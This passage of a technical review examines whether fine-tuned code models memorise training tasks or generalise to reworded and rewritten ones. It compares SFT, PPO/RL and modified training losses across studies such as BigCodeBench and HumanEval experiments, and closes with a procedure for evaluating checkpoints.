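For the fine-tuning experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained models on four fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the other 228 tasks and their rewrites. They compared SFT on the reference solutions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method whose reward here was a plain pass or fail. Both runs began from the same untuned model. The published figures for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

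| Llama-3.1-8B | Originals solved | Rewrites solved | Relative drop | Similarity to old solutions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59 (25.9%) | 37 (16.2%) | 0.373 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| SFT | 63 (27.6%) | 35 (15.4%) | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 (26.8%) | 39 (17.1%) | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

After SFT, the index was two and a half times as high, but the model solved only four more originals and two fewer rewrites than the untuned model. Differences that small could easily be chance. Most of the increase in the index comes from the change in similarity. The index would have risen to 0.152 if only the similarity had changed, and to 0.085 if only the drop in accuracy had changed.

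The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the same pattern. SFT raised both accuracy and the index, while PPO kept the index near or below its starting value. Longer training raised the index further:

| | Originals solved | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, early | 82 | 0.154 |
| Lowest validation loss | 86 | 0.173 |
| Late | 90 | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, early | 82 | 0.154 |
| Lowest validation loss | 93 | 0.186 |
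| Late | 97 | 0.222 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that late training can bring small gains in accuracy with disproportionately larger increases in the index. This is true of the Coder model, whose accuracy rose by 4% after the point of lowest validation loss while its index rose by 19%. But the other model's accuracy rose by 5% and its index by 4%.

### Programs that resemble the old solution

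The SFT model was tested on held-out tasks, so it had not trained on answers to them that it could fall back on. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that the model relied more on learned solution patterns or adapted less well to new requirements.

The difference in similarity between SFT and PPO may instead be largely a difference in style. SFT trains a model to reproduce BigCodeBench's reference solutions, which probably share much of their style, so a model trained on most of them will write programs that look more like the rest. PPO gives the model no reference solutions to imitate, so its programs are much less likely to move towards that style.

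The rewrites make it hard to tell whether a model has learned the task or its surface form, because a correct answer to a rewrite also resembles the old solution. One BigCodeBench task is to find the largest numbers in a list, and its rewrite is to find the smallest. The two reference solutions differ only in that the first calls `heapq.nlargest` and the second calls `heapq.nsmallest`. A model that writes the second one perfectly will score close to 1 for similarity to the first.

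The 2025 score partly corrected for this by subtracting similarity to the new solution, but the 2026 index has no such term. Zhang and colleagues also define a version for single tasks, which counts similarity only when a model solves the original task and fails the rewritten one. This excludes correct programs, but a failed attempt at `nsmallest` would still look much like the original `nlargest` solution. Running the original task's unit tests on the failed programs would be more decisive, because a program that returns the largest numbers would pass them.

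### Failing a rewrite for other reasons

Difficulty, as people judge it, does not fully explain the drop in accuracy on the rewrites. The programmers rated 11% of the BigCodeBench rewrites as harder than the originals. Even if a model failed all of these, and they were no more common among the tasks it could solve, they would account for a relative drop of about 0.11, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 0.459.

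Two tasks that are equally hard for a programmer may not be equally hard for a model. A programmer can return binary digits in reverse about as easily as in the usual order, but a model has seen the usual order far more often. It may do worse on the reversed version because it has had less practice, even if it isn't recalling a particular solution to the usual one. Zhang and colleagues accept that their control can't rule out this kind of shift away from the training data.

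A related error is to mistake the task for a more common one. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines benchmark tasks that several models consistently failed, and describes cases of "wrong problem mapping", in which a model assigns a task to the wrong class of problem and overlooks details in the prompt. Some of Llama's successes came from reading the prompt literally, where stronger models followed conventional practice or added their own assumptions. A model can misclassify a task it has never seen, and the result may look very much like memorisation.

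Sometimes a model fails a changed task only because it can't carry out one of the steps. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w. If the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w". GPT-4 did much worse than people, which critics had taken as a sign that it could only imitate familiar examples. Webb and colleagues suspected that it had trouble counting positions in the list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people. They tried only 120 puzzles this way, but the result is a good reason not to infer a missing skill from a failure on a changed task.

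*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a way to separate some of these cases. The experimenter gives the model the changed task and also asks a simpler question about the changed condition. If the task is to add numbers in base 9, for instance, the model also has to give the number that comes after a given one. A coding experiment could easily include the same check. For the rectangle task with a perimeter of 16 and one side of 3, the experimenter could ask what the function should return before asking for the code. If the model answers 15 and then writes a program that returns 48, it has interpreted the new requirement correctly but not applied it in the code.

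### A test with rewording only

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they used only changes that kept the meaning, and left changes of meaning to future work. They assume that a small change to the prompt sharply lowers a model's performance on memorised material, whereas performance declines gradually if the model has learned a skill that generalises.

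For code generation, they produced five paraphrases of each prompt and ordered them by distance from the original. They collected three answers to each version and defined the model's sensitivity as the largest drop in performance between consecutive versions. High sensitivity relative to other benchmarks or models counts as a "memorization advantage". For tasks that start from code, such as repairing a program, they renamed more and more of the variables.

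Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 on code generation. Djiré and colleagues take StarCoder's sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a large set of programming problems, as a sign of possible memorisation. Sensitivity was surprisingly low on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two collections of real software faults that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have generalised from this material instead of memorising it.

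A model that keeps its accuracy on reworded tasks may have learned the task, or it may have memorised examples. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained models to memorise, and these models kept almost all of their new accuracy when the wording changed. This is strong evidence against treating low sensitivity to rewording as proof of generalisation. Qwen2.5-Coder was among the least sensitive models on code generation, yet Chen, Pusarla and Ray suspect that a smaller version of it had trained on HumanEval and MBPP.

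Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may tolerate more noise around an item that appears very often in its training data, and that this may have happened with CVEFixes and Defects4J. They also accept that high sensitivity may come from a gap in a model's knowledge. Their measure has a further weakness. It uses the largest of several differences between small samples, which will usually be above zero even when the wording has no effect.

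### Is it a matter of degree?

Djiré and colleagues describe memorisation and generalisation as a spectrum. The best evidence for this comes from logic puzzles, where researchers could generate as many new examples as they needed.

Each person in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver works out who is who from what they say. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on sets of 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves as written but does not solve consistently after a small change. The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. As with Zhang and colleagues' Python tasks, it was generally higher for changes to the logic than for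 changes to the language alone.

The models were also learning to solve the puzzles. Their accuracy rose on new puzzles, usually including ones with a different number of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Llama3-8B's memorization score rose during training because the model solved more training puzzles in total, even though it failed on the changed versions of a smaller share of them. It solved some by memory and some by a method that also worked on the changed versions.

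How much the models depend on the familiar version also varies with the kind of change. When the prompt defined knights as liars, the fine-tuned models solved almost nothing, presumably because they kept using the word's usual meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' results for MBPP+, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did better on rewrites that reversed the logic, such as asking for the smallest item instead of the largest (80.9%), than on the originals (72.1%). When the rewrite changed a constraint, such as a limit or the step size of a loop, its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 48.8%. Each comparison involves fewer than 100 tasks, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be only noise.

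A model as a whole need not have learned only the task or only its surface form. It can have a general method for some tasks and stored answers for others, and its method can respond to some changes of meaning but not others. The question still has a fairly definite answer for a single task and a single change, especially if the experimenter runs the old tests as well as the new ones.

Zhang and colleagues could measure what narrow fine-tuning changes by running both tests before and after training. They already have rewordings and rewrites of all 228 held-out BigCodeBench tasks, and the untuned, SFT and PPO versions of three models.

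## What reduces the dependence on wording, and at what cost?

In the largest experiment on this question, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the loss. Liu and colleagues altered a benchmark's prompts and measured an average relative degradation of 78.2% in their base models, compared with 12.8% in copies fine-tuned on unaltered data. Fine-tuning on altered prompts lowered the degradation further, to 8.2%, but also reduced accuracy somewhat on the original prompts.

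### Training on altered prompts

Liu and colleagues used five open code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which they count as six because they ran CodeLlama-7B at two levels of numerical precision. Their clean training set had 30,087 programming instructions with answers, a little over half of them in Python. They made 32 altered versions of it by changing only the English, then fine-tuned each of the six models on each of the 33 sets, which gave 198 fine-tuned models.

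The text was altered in nine ways. Three added noise (typos, swapped letters and changed capitals). Three changed single words, by adding a synonym, replacing a word with a synonym or changing a word's ending. The last three changed whole sentences, by translating them into another language and back, putting them in the past tense or putting them in the future tense.

The tests used 161 problems from HumanEval and 427 from MBPP, and the detailed results are for HumanEval. Each table cell gives pass@1 in percent on the original prompts, followed by pass@1 on prompts altered with a mixture of all nine methods.

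| Model | Base | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 15.3 / 3.0 | 21.3 / 17.9 | 20.2 / 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 20.2 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 14.3 / 4.7 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 14.2 / 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 28.7 / 3.2 | 35.4 / 25.4 | 33.0 / 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 28.6 / 3.1 | 37.9 / 31.3 | 37.5 / 33.0 |
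| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 49.4 / 20.2 | 51.5 / 45.2 | 50.0 / 42.4 |
| Average | 26.1 / 6.2 | 30.9 / 26.3 | 29.9 / 26.8 |

After clean fine-tuning, the models solved about four times as many of the altered problems as before. This suggests that fine-tuning does not in general tie a model's skill to its training prompts, since that should have increased the loss of accuracy on altered problems. But the training set covered many kinds of task in several programming languages, so this was not narrow fine-tuning. Training on a single prompt template might have had a different effect.

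The base models' losses are also suspiciously large. StarCoderBase-1B lost 78% of its accuracy from whole-sentence changes alone, such as a new tense. In EvoEval, by contrast, base models lost almost no accuracy when the docstrings were reworded. The changes may also have disturbed the prompt's layout, which a base model needs to continue the code. If so, fine-tuning could have fixed a formatting problem without improving the models' understanding of new wording. In a small check of CodeGen-2B's programs, Liu and colleagues found eight syntax errors from the base model and none from the fine-tuned copies. This fits the formatting explanation but is too little evidence to confirm it.

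Some of the remaining loss may come from faulty alterations. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to check whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a threshold. In the altered version, the task is to check that "any two numbers are closer together", which could mean every pair.

According to Liu and colleagues, altered training data usually reduces relative degradation by 4 to 6 points and lowers pass@1 by 1 to 3 points. But in their scores, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on the altered prompts compared with clean fine-tuning and fell by 1.0 on the originals, so about two thirds of the narrowing of the gap came from lower accuracy on the originals. All of the net gain on altered prompts came from the two versions of CodeLlama. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, did worse on both kinds of prompt than after clean fine-tuning.

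### Which alterations, and how many?

For StarCoderBase-1B, Liu and colleagues report separate results for each group of alterations. The table gives pass@1, with the relative degradation in brackets.

| Test prompts | Trained on clean data | Trained on the same group | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text noise | 14.3% (33%) | 15.6% (13%) | 16.6% (18%) |
| Single words | 18.4% (14%) | 16.5% (4%) | 18.5% (8%) |
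| Whole sentences | 18.9% (11%) | 20.0% (3%) | 19.2% (5%) |

Relative degradation can be misleading, as the second row shows. Training on word changes cut it from 14% to 4%, but the model solved fewer of the altered problems than after clean training. Degradation fell because accuracy on the original prompts dropped from 21.3% to 17.1%. Two of the remedies that Zhang and colleagues tried lowered the memorization score in much the same way.

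Across all the models, training on text noise or on the mixture reduced degradation most reliably. Training on whole-sentence changes, which come closest to ordinary rewording, brought no statistically significant improvement. StarCoderBase-1B, at least, had less room to improve, because it lost only 11% on such prompts after clean training. When Liu and colleagues analyzed the mixed test alone, comparing six models, none of the four kinds of altered training data brought a significant improvement.

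They also varied the share of altered training examples from 10% to 100%. Shares of 50% to 70% gave the best balance, with CodeLlama-7B's degradation about 20 points lower than after training on unaltered examples alone. Accuracy on the original prompts fell by less than 5 points at every share. The benefit did not rise steadily with the share, so the exact optimum probably means little.

With 60% of the examples altered, doubling the data to about 60,000 examples cut degradation by roughly a quarter to a third in four of the six models. Tripling the data mostly brought no further gain. Liu and colleagues used the same HumanEval problems to judge the best share of altered examples and data size and to report the results, so the gains at those settings may be slightly overstated. Early tests on Java and C++ showed a notable loss of performance, so the results may not apply beyond Python.

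A model can also be trained to paraphrase the question as part of its answer. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models on multiple-choice questions to restate each question, paraphrase it, and check that the same option was still right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, and the average standard deviation across three wordings fell from about 22 points to 16. On mathematics the deviation fell from 26 points to 20, but accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%.

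The benchmark contains only questions on which this Llama model had been inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent. Qwen3-4B, which was not used to choose the questions, improved in both accuracy and consistency, though its consistency on general knowledge rose only slightly. Choi did not train a copy on the same questions without the paraphrasing step, so training on the questions alone could explain some of the gains.

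### Instructions that change the answer

A model trained on paraphrases that leave the right answer unchanged can still learn to ignore the instruction. In the Sokoban experiment, Lin and colleagues prevented this with varied instructions that also called for different answers. *MetaLint* (Naik, Baghel and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to code linting, the task of finding lines that break a rule of good practice.

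Naik and colleagues ran Ruff, an ordinary linter that checks code against fixed rules, on public Python files to produce about 53,000 training examples covering 50 rules. Each prompt described a single rule and gave a file to check. The model had to list the lines that broke that rule and ignore violations of any others, so the right answer for a file depended on the instruction.

After SFT, Naik and colleagues used DPO. They had the model answer each prompt five times, graded the answers with a linter, and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair whose grades clearly differed.

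The hardest test used 15 practices that Ruff could not check, taken from proposals for improving Python. For example, one recommends `secrets.choice` over `random.choice` when security matters, so the model has to judge what the code is for. The table gives the F-score for Qwen3-4B answering without step-by-step reasoning. The F-score combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations found.

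| Training | Trained rules | Similar new rules | Distant new rules | Hard new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 25.9 |
| SFT, one rule per prompt | 82.8 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 83.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 70.4 |
| SFT, one generic prompt | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 0.0 |

For the last row, Naik and colleagues kept about 50,000 of the same Ruff examples but replaced every rule with a general request to find code quality issues. The resulting model scored zero. It had not been through DPO, so the fair comparison is with SFT on specific instructions, which scored 13.8, less than the untrained model. Naik and colleagues conclude that the specific instructions caused the transfer, rather than the data or DPO, but they compare the zero with 70.4, the score of a model that had been through DPO.

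The score of zero may exaggerate the damage, because an answer counted only if it identified the right kind of violation. A model trained to report Ruff's rules without being told which one to look for has little chance of naming a practice it has never seen. The high score probably required specific instructions, but SFT on them was clearly not enough to produce it.

SFT did better when its answers included reasoning. It raised the reasoning version's score on distant new rules from 76.2 to 87.7, though the score on the hard practices fell from 53.5 to 49.7. DPO then raised both scores.

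The version of MetaLint with the best result, the one without reasoning, reported a violation in 24.5% of the files that had none, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4o, which found nearly as many of the real violations. With reasoning, MetaLint's false-alarm rate was 5.1%, but it found only half of the violations. Naik and colleagues did not test different wordings of the same rule, so their experiment shows how a model can learn to use an instruction but does not measure how much its accuracy depends on the phrasing.

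### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

DPO's success where SFT failed resembles the well-known claim about RL that Chu, Zhai and colleagues made in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the card game that Lin and colleagues later used and on finding a route through city streets. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. In the route task, directions changed from absolute, such as "north", to relative, such as "left".

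After some initial SFT, one copy of the model received more SFT and another received RL, with equal amounts of computation. The table shows accuracy under the new rules, measured as the share of card problems solved or of individual navigation steps chosen correctly.

| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
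| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation results look much like the failure on Sokoban, where models kept using the old names for the moves. Models trained with RL avoided this failure even though their training prompts also stated only one rule, so a fixed instruction is not enough to cause it, and the training method matters too.

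However, RL's gains on the cards were small and seem to have depended on repeated attempts. During RL, the model could revise an answer after feedback from a checking program. Accuracy on the text version under the new rule rose by 0.5 points with one round of checking and by 6.0 points with ten.

Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed SFT first. Without SFT, the base model wrote such rambling answers that training made no progress. When they started from a model with far too much SFT, RL could not recover its accuracy under the new rules.

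Lin and colleagues replied that the SFT data was at fault. Their SFT models, trained with varied instructions and written-out reasoning, matched or beat the RL models on their benchmarks. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) also attribute the difference to data. They argue that for vision-language models, RL in effect concentrates on examples of medium difficulty, while SFT uses all the examples regardless of difficulty.

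The amount of data may also matter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that RL usually learns from many more answers than SFT. They trained Qwen models on mathematics problems, using eight attempts per problem for RL and normally one correct solution for SFT, and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one solution per problem did worse than RL.

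They then enlarged the SFT set. With about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number RL had produced, SFT did nearly as well as RL. When they added 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, SFT did as well as RL. Incorrect attempts can help because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. SFT did better than RL with the best set of this size, which took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

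That recipe doesn't replace RL, because a model trained with RL has to write 90% of the data. Some of the differences may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the SFT model taught by the larger model alone scored 1.1%. Guessing would score around 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find many of the model's answers.

Hou and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about a much simpler model. In this model, each question has $K$ correct answers, and a different cue in the prompt points to each one. In the SFT data, one answer is common and the rest are rare. At test time, the prompt contains only one cue, so only the matching answer is correct.

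RL rewards all correct answers equally, and in this model it learns to use every cue, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/K^3$. SFT does as well on answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its training data, but it is right at most half the time on answers that make up no more than $1/K$. The theorem does not cover answers in between.

With $K = 100$, and ignoring constants, the upper threshold is about 22% and the lower one is 1%. At most four of the hundred answers could each make up 22% of the data, so the theorem cannot show that SFT would match RL on all of them. The thresholds apply to each answer's share of the data, and a larger sample from the same source adds copies of a rare answer without raising its share on average. The proof also assumes a single attention layer, one training step, very long prompts, and cues that are already linked to their answers.

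None of these experiments tested reworded coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that PPO kept their memorization index for code models low while SFT raised it, but part of that difference may reflect only programming style. A developer who already trains with unit tests has some reason to expect RL to preserve flexibility better than prolonged SFT on a single template, but how much this would help on reworded programming tasks is unknown.

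### Changing the training loss

Another approach keeps the SFT data and changes how the model learns from it. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, change one line of the loss. If a model gives probability $p$ to the next token of the reference answer, the ordinary loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $1/p$ is 2 for a token with a probability of 50% and 100 for one with a probability of 1%. SFT therefore gives the most weight to the model's least likely tokens, including arbitrary choices such as an unusual variable name. Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by $p$, which cancels this factor. They report better results than standard SFT in mathematics, code generation and tasks with images. The change may also slow training when the model does need to learn the unlikely token.

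Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, address a different problem, which is that a base model has often already memorised part of the fine-tuning data. They argue that this leaves training stuck in a poor solution. In a first test, they removed the 10% of examples that a model had memorised most strongly, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose substantially despite the smaller dataset.

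Their method keeps all the data but limits how much detail about each prompt the model can use. It takes the model's internal representation $h$ of a prompt from a middle layer and turns it into a compressed, partly random version $z$. For each example, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\left[\,\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \beta \log p_\theta(y \mid z)\right].$$

The KL term measures how far the distribution of $z$ for this prompt is from a fixed bell curve $p(z)$. If $z$ had the same distribution for every prompt, the term could be zero, but $z$ would then contain no information about the task. The last term prevents this by rewarding a $z$ from which the model can still predict the answer $y$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of the terms.

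The main test was in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-7B on problems written by people, with ten programs per problem:

| Training | pass@1 | At least one of ten correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 44.2% | 24.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 42.6% | 57.8% | 27.6% |
| With the bottleneck | 52.0% | 55.8% | 48.1% |

The bottleneck made the model more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally, which matters to a user who asks only once. It did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once. On HumanEval, it raised pass@1 for Llama-3-8B from 56.7% with ordinary SFT to 61.6%. The published figures for CodeLlama contain an error, because they show a lower chance of at least one success in ten attempts than in five, which is impossible.

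Wang and colleagues varied the randomness of the answers but not the wording of the prompts. Their method might help if it discards irrelevant details of phrasing. It could also do harm when the training instructions never change, because a fixed instruction doesn't help predict the right answer in training, so compression can discard it. Testing the two fine-tuned models on reworded prompts would show which effect is stronger.

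### A practical procedure

Developers can act on this evidence without a new training method, first by varying the prompt templates in the training set to include short commands, longer descriptions, docstrings and messages from real users. Some instructions should also change the correct program, for instance by asking for the smallest item instead of the largest, so that the model has to use them. Adding typos is worthwhile if users make them, but it doesn't replace rewording. After training on text noise alone, StarCoderBase-1B solved 16.6% of the problems with whole-sentence changes, compared with 18.9% after clean training.

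The next step is to hold out whole phrasings from training, as well as tasks. If a developer splits the prompts at random, the same templates will appear in training and testing, and a model that depends on them will look robust. Liu and colleagues altered the training and test sets with the same nine methods, so even their modest gains may not carry over to other kinds of rewording. The lists of alternative names in text-to-SQL had the same weakness.

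Suppose a developer has 2,000 tasks and ten styles of prompt. One reasonable split is to train on 1,200 tasks in six styles, compare checkpoints on another 400 tasks in the original style and two new styles, and keep the last 400 tasks and two styles for a final test. People who have not seen the original prompts should write some of the held-out versions. If results varied as much as in the earlier example with 200 tasks, the rewording gap measured on 400 tasks would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. A one-point difference between checkpoints would mean little, and a second training run would be more informative.

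Developers need to test checkpoints on prompts with both the original and new instructions throughout training. In Lin and colleagues' runs with fixed instructions, testing only the original prompts would have missed the collapse under new instructions. Testing both is particularly useful before RL, since Chu and colleagues could not use RL to repair a model after too much SFT.

The checkpoint with the smallest gap is not necessarily the best one, because a model can narrow the gap by getting worse at the original prompts. A better rule is to estimate the share $w$ of requests that will differ from the training style and choose the checkpoint with the highest

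$$(1-w)\,P_{\text{orig}} + w\,P_{\text{rew}}.$$

In Liu and colleagues' averaged results, training on altered data lowered the score on the original prompts by 1.0 point and raised it on the altered prompts by about 0.5. With those changes, it would improve the overall average only if more than about two thirds of requests resembled the altered prompts.
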